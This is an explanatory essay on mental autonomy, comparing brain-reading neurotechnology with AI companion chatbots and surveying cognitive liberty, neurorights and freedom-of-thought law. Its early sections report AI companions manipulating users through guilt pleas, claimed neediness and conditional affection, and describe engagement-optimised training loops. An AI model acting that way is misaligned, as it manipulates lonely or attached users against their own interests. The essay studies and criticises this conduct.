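# Protecting mental autonomy from AI systems with neural or intimate access

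## Mental autonomy and the two kinds of access

Mental autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs, desires and decisions through their own thinking. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators are trying to work out how to protect it from two kinds of AI system. One kind has access to people through a device that reads or stimulates the nervous system. The other is a chatbot that people confide in and grow attached to.

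An example of neural access is a headband that records the electrical activity of a student's brain while she watches a lecture. Software estimates from the recording how attentive she is and shows a prompt on her screen when the estimate falls. The prompt may tell her to sit up and listen, but it may also offer her a paid upgrade when she is least likely to read the terms. Intimate access can require no hardware beyond a phone. For example, a man who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for months types that he is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it hurts when he leaves, and he stays another half hour.

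Both examples are close to things people have already built or experienced. *NeuroPilot* (Islam, Ishtiaque and colleagues, 2025) describes a headband system that alerts students after about eight seconds of inattention, though it is meant to help them concentrate, not to sell them anything. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described AI companions that claimed to need them and made love conditional on how much the user put in. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him.

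Nobody forced the student or the man to do anything, and each could say afterward that the choice was their own. If anything is troubling, it is how they came to make that choice.

### Deliberation and influence

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons before believing, wanting or deciding something. People don't deliberate about everything, and parents, teachers, friends and advertisers shape their minds all the time, so mental autonomy cannot mean freedom from influence. *Why we turn to AI systems*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes two conditions. A person must be able, at least in principle, to notice an influence, judge it against their own goals and contest it, and the influencer must not exploit superior knowledge of that person's weak points to bypass deliberation. *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, a paper in moral philosophy, is stricter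 and treats influence as fully permissible only where it seeks to engage a person's rational faculties.

Coercion moves a person by force or threat. Persuasion gives a person reasons they can assess. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor honest reason-giving, and philosophers dispute where it begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counts guilt trips and emotional blackmail among the tactics people ordinarily call manipulative, but reports no agreement on whether the mark of manipulation is bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Whether the two examples count as manipulation can depend on which account we use. If manipulation has to be hidden, the student's case qualifies because she has no idea why the offer came when it did. The man's case may not, because he can read every word of the plea, even though guilt trips are among the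 most familiar examples of manipulation.

### Neural access

Neurotechnology refers to devices and methods that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system. A device that measures this activity is said to "read" it. An electroencephalography (EEG) headband reads through electrodes on the scalp. An implant reads from inside the skull at higher resolution, but requires surgery. Both produce neural data, a signal from which software must still estimate a mental state, so "reading" here does not mean observing thoughts directly.

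Neural access has no sharp boundary. UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, covers neural data, and also eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance when someone can use them to infer mental states. A watch with no brain sensor can therefore raise much the same question as a brain-sensing headband.

Writing means altering neural activity, usually by electrical or magnetic stimulation. Deep brain stimulation, for example, eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by delivering current through implanted electrodes. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) contrast two devices that might improve concentration, one by stimulating the brain and the other by alerting the wearer when she gets distracted. The difference matters for mental autonomy because the wearer perceives an alert and can ignore it, whereas stimulation acts on the state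 of mind in which she would decide whether to ignore it.

With most stimulators in clinical use, a clinician sets the current and later adjusts the settings based on what the patient reports. Engineers call this open-loop control. A closed-loop system senses a person's state, responds, measures the effect and adjusts its next response. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) defines the neural version as a device that reads and analyses brain activity and adapts its stimulation without human intervention.

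### Intimate access

A companion system is a conversational AI that its makers design, or its users come to treat, as a friend, partner or confidant. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship.

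A neural device needs a sensor to collect data, whereas users of a companion chatbot supply it themselves in conversation. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, people disclose more readily when the exchange feels mutual and leaves them less exposed than talking to another person would. If the chatbot has memory, its replies can draw on what the user confessed months earlier. How much memory adds to the appeal is uncertain. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past chats made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model. Companion chatbots are also available at any hour, including late at night or straight after a quarrel, when a friend would be asleep and the user is perhaps not at their most reflective.

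Attachment strengthens the effect of the other features because it makes the system harder to ignore or leave. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) complained to an AI companion that the gifts, flowers and poems had stopped coming. Some systems encourage attachment through what Kirk and colleagues call "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and shows of personal investment.

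None of this is bad in itself. Constant availability and a non-judgmental manner also bring relief to people who face stigma or have few others to talk to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people the confidence to act of their own volition, but finds the evidence on AI companions mixed.

### The loop that both share

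*The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) treats brain-reading wearables and AI companions as one problem of cognitive liberty, the claimed right to control one's own mind. One reason to group them is that both can run the same closed loop, in which the system senses something about a person, infers a state from it, chooses a response, measures the effect, and adjusts.

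The public record on AI companions is unusually full. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined the language models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. The steps correspond to those in the student headband case as follows.

| Step | Headband of Islam and colleagues | Meta's process, from Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
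| Sense | Electrodes on the forehead record brain activity | Meta logs conversations and users' reactions |
| Infer | A classifier labels each stretch of recording attentive or inattentive | Scoring models predict which reply people will prefer and whether the user will write again within ten minutes |
| Choose | Software issues an alert after about eight seconds of inattention | High-scoring replies become training examples for the next version |
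| Measure | The headband goes on recording | A week-long randomised test compares use of the new and old versions |
| Adjust | Later alerts follow the same rule | Engineers release the better version and begin again |

Meta's engineers could not train a model on engagement directly, because engagement is a statistic about users' later behaviour and cannot be differentiated, so they built scoring models as a substitute. The scores mostly reflected the judgement of trained annotators, who ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team tried several user signals but kept only two, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, which it used to select training examples. The weekly tests then measured breadth (the share of periods in which a user was active, averaged over users) and depth (total use divided by the number of people who used the product at all). Seven of the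 eight versions released to the public raised engagement, with best gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which lowered depth by 2.9% even though it did unusually well by the scoring model, winning 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. The team had trained it towards replies that scored well but that people did not like.

A loop of this kind optimizes for whatever its operators measure, and neither breadth nor depth distinguishes a user who stays because the conversation is good from one who stays out of guilt. Therapeutic systems have the same problem. *SAGE* (2026) describes repeatedly tuning the instructions given to Ash, a mental health support chatbot, on real users, with next-day return as the main measure. Clinicians review the candidate instructions, and the team discards any that do worse on tests for safety or flattering agreement. The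 developers defend next-day return as a proxy for benefit because software can log it without surveying users, and because heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. They may be right, but people who are getting better may also be more likely to come back, in which case the association would be weak evidence that the extra use helps them.

The two loops differ in speed and in whom they learn from. *EEGBiFormer* (2026) proposes a headset that picks audio to suit one wearer's focus, with a target delay of less than a tenth of a second between brain signal and sound. Meta's cycle took far longer and changed the replies that everyone received. A companion's reply also depends on what the particular user has written, so each conversation is a fast loop within a slow one that spans the whole population. The user therefore encounters habits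 of speech that were selected by other people's reactions.

### Ways round deliberation

With a headset that only reads, the student's autonomy is most vulnerable to the timing of the offer. She sees the offer and may even think about it, but the software chose the moment by estimating when she would think least.

Stimulation can bypass a person's thinking altogether. Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient, X, whose implant regulates her mood with a self-learning algorithm. She has agreed to stimulation that works on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After some months, the algorithm detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates the brain's dopamine reward circuitry instead. The episode passes, but X becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. The algorithm kept depression away, as its designers intended, but nobody gave X a reason to feel or act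 differently. Separately, Tesink and colleagues think her original consent arguably does not cover the result.

Companions are harder to classify because they use words, which can carry reasons. When one person tells another "It hurts when you leave," that is a good reason to stay a while. But if a companion says it and nothing in the system feels hurt, the man is responding to a reason that does not exist. Where developers select for continued conversation, a plea can survive training because people stayed after reading it, whatever made them stay. The man can notice the plea, judge it and argue with it, which is roughly what the Centre for Future Generations asks for, but he cannot notice the selection behind it.

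A companion can also reduce the range of other reasons a person hears. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, whose parents opposed her going to a concert, recalled her companion telling her that they might not understand how precious that kind of fulfilment was to her. A single remark like that is fairly harmless, and a friend might make it, but a companion that regularly made such remarks would leave the user taking fewer people's objections seriously.

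The systems also differ in how easily people can stop using them. A headband comes off in a second, unlike an implant. Anyone can close a chat window, but *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes how subscriptions, stored memories and a company's control over the model can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence.

### What exists and what is forecast

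Implants that both sense and stimulate are in medical use. *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems* names the Medtronic Percept and the NeuroPace device, which responds to brain activity and reduces seizures. Consumer headbands that estimate attention also exist, but the evidence for them is weaker. Islam and colleagues report 88.77% accuracy on people who were not in their classifier's training data. However, their inattentive recordings came from students who watched a blurred, silent video or sat with their eyes shut, which is probably easier to distinguish from listening than ordinary mind-wandering is. Only five people tried the live alerts, always after a period without them, so practice or novelty could account for some of the improvement. *EEGBiFormer* reports that continuous live operation was impractical in a study with many participants,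 and that 37 people heard a fixed selection of audio instead.

Patient X is hypothetical. Tesink and colleagues expect self-learning algorithms to drive such implants but do not report a case. In *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the European Commission's ethics advisers warn of systems that could infer hidden mental states and shape thinking through continuous feedback, but acknowledge that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed. The headset that sells to inattentive users is also a projection from existing parts. Meta, however, began running the companion loop on public traffic in July 2024, in products with millions of users. This makes intimate access the more pressing concern for now, even if neural access might one day go deeper.

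There are four competing views on how to protect mental autonomy. Some lawyers and ethicists want human rights to protect the mind explicitly, through new rights or a stronger interpretation of freedom of thought. Some philosophers defend a moral right against influence that ignores a person's reasons. Others rely on ordinary wrongs, such as deception and exploitation, and on duties of loyalty for those who hold people's trust. Radsch wants both these duties and stronger rights. Defenders of adult choice respond that adults may decide for themselves which neural devices to wear and which AI companions to confide in. The four camps disagree partly about principle and partly about what neural devices can do, how companions affect their users' choices, where persuasion becomes manipulation, and how much of this the law can reach.

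## Human rights for the mind, new and old

### The origins of cognitive liberty

The campaign for human rights that protect the mind began in the early 2000s, and its founders worried about drugs at least as much as devices. Richard Glen Boire, an American lawyer, co-founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics. Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive Liberty* (2004), a blog post introducing an interview with him, lists some questions of the time: whether a school may turn away a child with ADHD who refuses Ritalin, whether the state may drug a mentally ill person so that they can stand trial, and whether "hypersonic" advertising, which aims sound at particular listeners, invades mental privacy. The question about trials reached the US Supreme Court in *Sell v. United States*, in which Boire's centre filed a brief in 2002. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Richard Glen Boire, J.D* credits him with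 filing the first freedom-of-thought brief before the Court that year.

A chatbot's words act on the brain at least as directly as an advertisement heard in the street. So cognitive liberty has always covered more than neural devices, although later writers often limited it to them.

The neuroethicist Wrye Sententia defined cognitive liberty as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical ...". In *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004), she applied the idea to technologies for improving human cognition and hoped to leave as many decisions as possible to individuals. She regarded it as an update of freedom of thought for an age in which others can monitor and manipulate cognition, and as a precondition of almost every other freedom. Like Boire, she was thinking mainly of the state, and she argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government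 from forcibly manipulating citizens' mental states.

The German legal scholar Jan-Christoph Bublitz developed the legal argument in 2013. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) quotes him as finding it hard to conceive of a legal subject who lacks a mind and the ability to deliberate and act from reasons. If the law presupposes those abilities in everyone it addresses, it is odd that it protects the mind so much more vaguely than the body. Bublitz proposes a basic human right to "mental self-determination", his other name for cognitive liberty. It entitles people to alter their own mental states with neurotechnology and to refuse such alteration, and it brings an obligation to promote that freedom.

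Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, brought the idea of cognitive liberty to a wide audience with her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain* and a magazine article that year, *'Cognitive Liberty' Is the Human Right We Need to Talk About*. She defines it as "the right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences" and says it combines freedom of thought, mental privacy and self-determination, which includes the freedom to alter one's own mind. In her account, only freedom of thought is absolute, and courts and legislators would weigh the other two against the harm to society.

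Farahany intends cognitive liberty to apply to the digital age generally, not just to neurotechnology, so it can cover an AI companion that has no access to the user's brain. But it could support either side in a dispute over such a companion. A man who stays up because his companion says it hurts when he leaves might invoke his self-determination against the company that tuned it to say so, or equally against a regulator who tried to take the companion away.

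*Cognitive Compelling Interests*, a paper on American constitutional law, warns that a broad right of this kind could shield companies from regulation. In the early twentieth century, the US Supreme Court used economic liberty to strike down laws that protected workers, most famously in *Lochner v. New York*, and the paper foresees a possible "cognitive Lochnerism". It proposes that scholars work out in advance which public interests can justify limits on cognitive liberty. American courts already recognise an interest in protecting children's psychological well-being and another in keeping schoolchildren off addictive drugs. They have not settled whether the interest in preventing addiction extends to adults or to products other than drugs, and rules on AI companions may well depend on the answer.

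### Four rights and five

Marcello Ienca, an ethicist, and Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar, introduced the word "neuroright" in 2017 and proposed four such rights. They adopted the existing idea of cognitive liberty but included only the right to refuse, which would forbid anyone to force neurotechnology on a person. An employer who made staff wear headbands that monitor attention would presumably violate this right.

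The proposed right to mental privacy would forbid others to collect, store or share information from a person's brain without consent. It would cover signals that the person does not control or even know about, and it would apply before the person has put anything into words.

European law already includes a right to mental integrity, but Ienca and Andorno wanted to extend it beyond mental health to cover tampering with the brain. They define a threat to mental integrity as an action that directly accesses and manipulates a person's neural signals, without their informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. For example, someone who hijacked a brain-controlled wheelchair by overriding its user's signals would threaten the user's mental integrity.

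Ienca and Andorno added a right to psychological continuity because some changes to a person's mind do no obvious harm. An attacker who gained control of a brain implant might change the patient's emotions or impulses and leave them feeling well. They also cite an experiment in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to temporarily suppress part of the frontal cortex, and participants became more favourable towards criticism of their country. Doing that to people without their consent would violate their right to psychological continuity even if nobody suffered.

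Ienca and Andorno do not insist that any of the new rights be absolute. They see a case for scanning a suspect's brain under a court warrant after a serious crime, though they worry about its effect on the privilege against self-incrimination. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, would make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy", protected even from court orders.

Most of these protections do not cover AI companions. The definition of mental integrity requires direct manipulation of neural signals, so it excludes a chatbot that sends words to a screen, however much harm it does. The 2017 version of mental privacy protects information that a neural device records, which excludes a lonely person's typed confessions. In *On Neurorights*, Ienca (2021) later described the right more broadly, as also covering mental information that others infer from "proxy data" such as behaviour.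 That would include a companion's estimate of when its user feels lonely.

It is harder to tell whether the right to psychological continuity covers AI systems that use no brain data. Ienca and Andorno's example of a subtle violation is subliminal advertising, which reaches people through their eyes and ears. If that counts, an AI companion that shifts a user's preferences without their noticing should count too. Yet their conclusion limits the right to alterations made through neurotechnology. They might reconcile the two by noting that neuromarketing firms use brain measurements to find out which stimuli work. The right would then forbid an advertisement tuned on brain scans but allow an equally effective one tuned on clicks. It would also exclude Meta's loop merely because the loop uses no brain data.

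A second list began later in 2017, when the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and 23 colleagues published a call for neurorights in *Nature*. They named four areas of concern, which Yuste and others later developed into five rights. The NeuroRights Foundation now promotes these rights, according to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*. The descriptions below follow Ienca's account.

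| Neuroright | What it is meant to secure | What it would forbid or require |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | People choose their own actions | Forbids using neurotechnology to take over someone's decisions |
| Mental privacy | People can keep their thoughts from disclosure | Forbids taking or revealing neural data without consent |
| Personal identity | People control their own physical and mental integrity | Forbids altering someone's sense of self without consent |
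| Fair access to mental augmentation | The benefits of enhancement go to people justly | Requires governments to prevent an enhanced elite |
| Protection from bias | Technologies do not introduce prejudice | Forbids systems that discriminate |

This list has had more political success than Ienca and Andorno's, especially in Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021, but it is less precise. Ienca objects that its proponents use agency, freedom of thought and free will as if they were synonyms. Agency and free will are abilities that people have or lack, and a further argument is needed to show that an ability gives other people duties. A right to free will might protect the man from his companion's pleas, but only once someone has specified which influences take free will away. Ienca also notes that protection from bias applies to technologies with no link to the brain, such as chatbots.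 It is the one right on the list that plainly covers a companion, but it protects users from prejudice and does not address attachment.

### The argument from direct access

Advocates of new rights argue from history that people declare human rights in response to threats. When genetics made a new kind of personal information available, UNESCO and the UN adopted specific protections instead of relying on general privacy law. The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights of 1997 introduced a right not to know one's genetic information. Ienca and Andorno expect neurotechnology to lead to new rights in the same way. They note that the EU adopted its Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000, when discussion of the ethics of neuroscience had barely begun, and that the Charter's article on integrity mentions cloning and eugenics but no neural device.

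Judges did not fill the gap either, because they thought the mind needed no protection. In 1942 Justice Frank Murphy of the US Supreme Court wrote that even the most tyrannical government could not control the mind's inward workings. According to *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, the legal scholars Marc Blitz and Bublitz blame this assumption for the absence of any American doctrine that directly protects freedom of thought. If machines can now access the mind, that freedom will need legal protection.

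Ienca and Andorno's best argument is that ordinary privacy depends on a person's ability to filter what they disclose, and people cannot filter their brainwaves. Someone with a secret can decide whom to tell, and the law can then punish those who spread it. A person wearing an EEG headset has no such choice and may not know what the recording reveals. The information is also hard to separate from the brain activity that produces it, so a rule about records comes too late, and protection has to begin with the brain activity itself.

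They concede that interrogators, lie detectors, hypnotists and psychoactive drugs came first, but reply that those methods are crude and work through proxies such as speech and pulse, whereas neurotechnology gives far greater access. That is a claim about degree, and its strength depends on what the devices can do. People could already imagine direct access when states wrote the human rights treaties, including the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, adopted in 1966. *Neurorights in History* revisits José Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) and Elliot Valenstein's *Brain Control* (1973), books from a period, roughly the 1950s to the 1970s, when scientists were already stimulating brains and arguing about the ethics of it. The idea of changing a mood with an electrode is therefore older than cheap headsets and machine learning.

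The argument applies poorly to AI companions. They work through conversation, which legislators have always known about, and users decide what to type. An attached user may filter less than they would with a stranger, which is a reason to worry about attachment but does not support a right defined by access to neurons.

### What existing rights cover

The rival camp holds that courts can protect the mind with existing rights. The main candidate is freedom of thought, in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). Lawyers distinguish the inner side of this right, called the *forum internum*, from its outward expression. Governments may restrict public worship or teaching under certain conditions, but they may never interfere with the inner side. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors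 the ICCPR, stated in 1993 that the right covers thought "on all matters" and allows no limits on it.

In 2021 the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert, wrote a report on freedom of thought. It described mental privacy as a core attribute of the right and also discussed the alteration of thoughts. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Right to Personal Integrity*, explain that lawyers typically understand freedom of thought as protecting people from "impermissible alteration" of their thoughts. They also list practices that the Special Rapporteur considered possible infringements: psychological torture, the re-education of political prisoners, involuntary treatment for mental disorders, conversion practices without consent, and neurotechnology that alters mental states.

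In nearly all of these cases, somebody has power over a person who cannot refuse or leave, and a chatbot that the user opens every evening is very different from a re-education camp. Still, only the last item mentions a device. Prisoners are re-educated through words, repetition and pressure, so the right already covers some influence exerted without direct access to the brain. In a leading commentary on the ICCPR, Manfred Nowak and William Schabas go further and say that governments must also refrain from manipulation. The right to freedom of opinion in Article 19 may suit companions even better, since Ligthart and colleagues regard the freedom to form opinions by reasoning as essential to it.

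Mental integrity is the other candidate. Article 3 of the EU Charter gives everyone "the right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". The European Court of Human Rights has recognised a similar right as part of private life under Article 8 ECHR, and has applied it to bullying at school, well-founded fear of violence and damage to reputation, none of which involves access to the brain. Ligthart and colleagues report that the right applies only if the effect on a person is "sufficiently adverse". That threshold is low for the body. A cheek swab taken against someone's will interferes with bodily integrity even though it is quick and painless, whereas having to wear a seat belt does not. Nobody yet knows where the threshold lies for the mind. Ligthart and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the right protects people from being secretly given antidepressants that make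 them happier, or from having their preferences changed by subliminal advertising.

A user of an AI companion would face another obstacle, because human rights treaties bind states, not the companies that run companions. A complaint is still possible, since Article 17 of the ICCPR, on privacy, obliges states to legislate against interference by private parties as well as by officials. But the complaint would be that the government had failed to regulate the company, which is a slower and less certain route than suing the company itself.

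The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Bublitz, who did much to establish cognitive liberty as a legal concept, also considers it part of the existing right to freedom of thought. In 2017 Ienca and Andorno argued that all four of their rights qualified for recognition, but by 2021 Ienca thought it simpler to treat neurorights by default as new readings of old rights, and to test each one before calling it new. *Neurorights*, a 2026 article on legal reform in Brazil and elsewhere in the global south, finds a similar view in part of the literature. Kellmeyer takes a middle position in *'Neurorights'*. He thinks the law has enough well-conceived rights but too few ways of applying them. The companion cases support his view, since a judge could apply several articles to them but has almost no precedent to follow under any.

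### How much an absolute right can cover

The right to freedom of thought is attractive because it is absolute, but this also makes it hard to apply. If the right protects every thought, any change to a thought without consent is an interference, and no interference can be justified, then a billboard that makes a passer-by want coffee violates human rights, and so does a friend who mentions that it is raining. Avoiding this result requires giving up one of the three assumptions, and each choice has different consequences for AI companions.

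The European Court of Human Rights appears to have abandoned the idea that every thought is protected. It has repeatedly held that Article 9 covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". In a British case, Lord Nicholls took this to mean that a belief must concern a fundamental problem. Ligthart and colleagues call this the moderate view. Under it, Article 9 protects a person's religion, politics and philosophy, and perhaps their deepest wishes, but not their trivial preferences. The court has used the test only in cases about the outward expression of beliefs, although Ligthart and colleagues argue that its wording must cover inner thought too.

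On the moderate view, an absolute right is workable because it is narrow. It would apply to an AI companion that talked a user out of her religion by illicit means, but not to one that kept a man up for half an hour, because when he goes to bed is not a fundamental problem. The word "thought" also excludes many of the effects that worry critics of companions, such as guilt and attachment. Treaty terms take their ordinary meaning, and Ligthart and colleagues doubt that feelings or inclinations are thoughts in the ordinary sense. Ienca therefore adds a condition to the proposal that freedom of thought could be enough on its own. The right would have to cover the whole inner life, including emotion and the unconscious. A right that broad would cover the man whose companion kept him up, and it would also cover the coffee drinker.

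Bublitz defends what Ligthart and colleagues call the robust view, on which the right protects thinking itself and any mental state with content. Defenders of this view must deny that every influence is an interference, and a distinction Bublitz drew with the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel could justify that denial. Direct interventions, such as drugs and electrodes, bypass the senses. Indirect ones, such as speech and pictures, pass through perception, which gives the person a chance to detect them, filter them and argue back. If only direct interventions count as interference, the right can be both broad and absolute without prohibiting advertising.

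Neither do the makers of companions, since everything a companion does is indirect. But the distinction between direct and indirect interventions assumes that people can control how what they perceive affects them, which isn't always true. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, reports an objection from Zohny and colleagues, who imagine a brain-to-brain interface that sends information straight to the brain in a form the receiver can consider and reject like any other perception. That intervention is direct but leaves the receiver in control. A companion's plea is indirect, yet it may weaken the man's control because he perceives the words but not how they were selected.

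The remaining option is to let some interferences be justified, as courts already do with mental integrity under Article 8. A judge could then accept that a companion's behaviour affects a user's mind, ask whether the effect is adverse enough, and weigh it against the reasons for allowing the behaviour, including the comfort it gives the user. This is the most practical of the three options for companions, but it removes the mind's unconditional protection. Ligthart and colleagues consider what this could mean for convicted offenders, and conclude that the state could plausibly justify the minor bodily interference of non-invasive brain stimulation as a means of preventing serious crime. How much the effects on the offender's mind would change that conclusion depends on the scope of the right to mental integrity, which is still unsettled.

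### Too many rights

Critics of new rights often complain of "rights inflation", the tendency to call everything desirable a human right. If there are too many rights, people may stop taking any of them seriously, including the right not to be tortured. Ienca and Andorno accept this danger and propose to judge new rights by tests from earlier writers. The philosopher James Nickel requires that a new right protect something very important from a common and serious threat, that its burdens be justifiable, and that most countries be able to implement it. The lawyer Philip Alston asks, among other things, that it add to existing law, be capable of very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable obligations.

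Ienca and Andorno believe that their four rights pass. They argue that cognitive liberty underlies all other liberties, so it cannot be reduced to an existing right and cannot inflate the list of rights. This doesn't follow, because a right can be fundamental and still duplicate another. Freedom of thought is already on the list, and in 1937 Justice Benjamin Cardozo described it in almost the same terms, as the indispensable condition of nearly every other freedom.

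Neurorights also have trouble meeting Nickel's requirement that a right address a common and serious threat. Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, doubts that anyone will soon decode people's mental processes and directly manipulate their decisions, as Yuste and colleagues fear. Defenders can answer that treaties take decades, so it would be foolish to wait for the harm. This argument has some force, but it supports a declaration of principles better than a binding right, because a right that nobody can yet violate is hard to define well. AI companions are already common enough to meet the first part of Nickel's requirement, whether or not the threat from them is serious.

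The proposed new rights are weakest on precision. In Cassinadri's survey of mental integrity, writers variously define it as mastery over one's own mind, freedom from mental harm, protection from alienation from one's own mental states, an umbrella for identity and agency, and a positive claim to treatment that restores mental function. A government that promised to respect all of these would not know what its obligations were. Existing rights are little more precise. The European court has left its own "sufficiently adverse" test vague, and freedom of thought has been in force for decades without a settled definition of thought.

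### Brain and mind

Rainey also objects that talk of neurorights treats the brain and the mind as one thing. Ienca defines neurorights as rules for protecting "the human brain and mind". The brain is part of the body, and rights over the body already protect it, but Rainey finds it hard to say what damage to the mind's integrity would be. Unlike a blow, which leaves a bruise that a court can inspect, a lie or unwelcome news may change a mind a great deal without breaking anything. Rainey cites the philosopher Andrea Lavazza, who defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their mental states, such that nobody may alter them without consent in order to condition the person in any way. Telling a colleague a useful fact could violate that standard. Sententia's definition requires people to control their "electrochemical thought process", and Rainey asks whether anybody ever does. He concludes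 that data protection law and the ordinary standards of reasoning make the new rights unnecessary. Kellmeyer adds that protecting the mental realm by protecting the brain would require knowing precisely how experiences correspond to brain processes, which neuroscience cannot establish.

The objection succeeds against any right that treats a change in the brain as the wrong in itself. Teachers, novels and quarrels all change the brain. *Cognitive Compelling Interests* speculates that researchers may one day show that even a calm breeze is measurably "psychoactive". But the gap between brain and mind is also a reason to doubt Rainey's confidence in bodily rights. Magnetic or electrical stimulation through the scalp causes little more than itching and tingling, while its intended effects on mood or aggression may be substantial. A court that looked only at the body would judge the procedure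 about as serious as a cheek swab. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that the mental effects may be the more serious interference, and this is a good reason to have a right that concerns the mind itself, whether that right is new or a clarification of an existing one.

Defining a right of that kind means specifying, without reference to neurons, which changes to a mind are wrongful. Cassinadri proposes that an influence violates mental integrity if the person has not consented to it, it bypasses their reasoning and it causes mental harm. He borrows the idea of bypassing from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. If the influence bypasses reasoning but does no harm, Cassinadri classes it as a violation of cognitive liberty, provided it is significant. For example, he considers a perfume that stirs a faint emotion in passers-by permissible, but a chemist who devised one that made everybody fall in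 love with him would violate their cognitive liberty. Cassinadri admits he has no clear threshold between the two.

His test gives Rainey the identifiable duty that Lavazza's definition lacks, and it applies regardless of the medium. It could apply to the companion in the earlier study that made love conditional on how much the user put in, if the user was distressed and had been influenced by something other than reasons. The man who lost half an hour's sleep has suffered too little to claim a violation of his mental integrity, so he would have to argue that his cognitive liberty was at stake.

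Ienca and the ethicist Effy Vayena had already extended cognitive liberty to social media and online manipulation in 2018, in an article on Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data for political targeting. Of the human rights proposals, these versions, which apply regardless of the medium, most clearly cover AI companions. But applying them requires distinguishing wrongful influence from ordinary persuasion, since most words that change a person's mind wrong nobody. A right against interference by electrodes can avoid that problem. Ienca acknowledges that manipulation still lacks a clear definition. Until it has one, a court applying such a right would struggle to explain why a friend may tell someone that it hurts when he leaves but an AI companion may not.

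## The right against influence that ignores reasons

Thomas Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) offers a way to tell which changes to a mind are wrongful without mentioning neurons. Douglas, the Oxford philosopher from whom Cassinadri borrowed the idea of bypassing, argues that everyone has a moral right against interference with their mind, much like the right against interference with their body. This right protects people from some actions that alter their mental states through a process that doesn't respond to the reasons for or against the change. The change must also be significant, according to *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), a summary from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, where Douglas works.

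Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, compares ways of making someone believe that it will soon rain. If a man electrically stimulates the neural circuits behind a woman's belief, he interferes with her mind. If he points to dark clouds on the horizon or truthfully reports the forecast, he influences her mind without interfering with it. The process matters because the electrodes would make her expect rain in any weather, whereas under a clear sky he would have no clouds to point to.

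Douglas uses "right" in a fairly modest sense. Other people owe you a duty not to treat you in a certain way, but strong enough reasons can override the duty, and no state has to enforce it. You can waive the right by consenting, and you can forfeit it, as someone who attacks a passer-by probably forfeits his right not to be held down. An influence can therefore be an interference and still be permissible, which avoids the difficulty that an absolute freedom of thought runs into.

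### The case of Lucien

Douglas's main argument relies on judgements about cases. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) gives a simple pair. In the first, a barista thinks a regular customer looks low and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second, she thinks he looks wheezy and secretly adds a mild asthma drug, which helps him breathe more easily. Both drugs help, yet the antidepressant seems the worse thing to slip someone, or at least wrong in a different way. A right over the body cannot explain this difference, since both drugs enter the body in the same way and intrude on it about equally.

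Douglas argues at greater length in the 2024 article, repeatedly changing one case to rule out possible explanations of why it is wrong. Lucien has been gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate attaches electrodes to his head and passes a small current through the mood centres of his brain. He feels much better for a week, with no side effects. Douglas thinks, plausibly, that she has wronged Lucien.

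Influencing someone without asking first is not always wrong. A person who compliments a stranger on his clothes, or tells him off for dropping litter, gives him no chance to refuse but does him no wrong. A right to refuse must therefore depend on some deeper right, which Douglas tries to identify by elimination.

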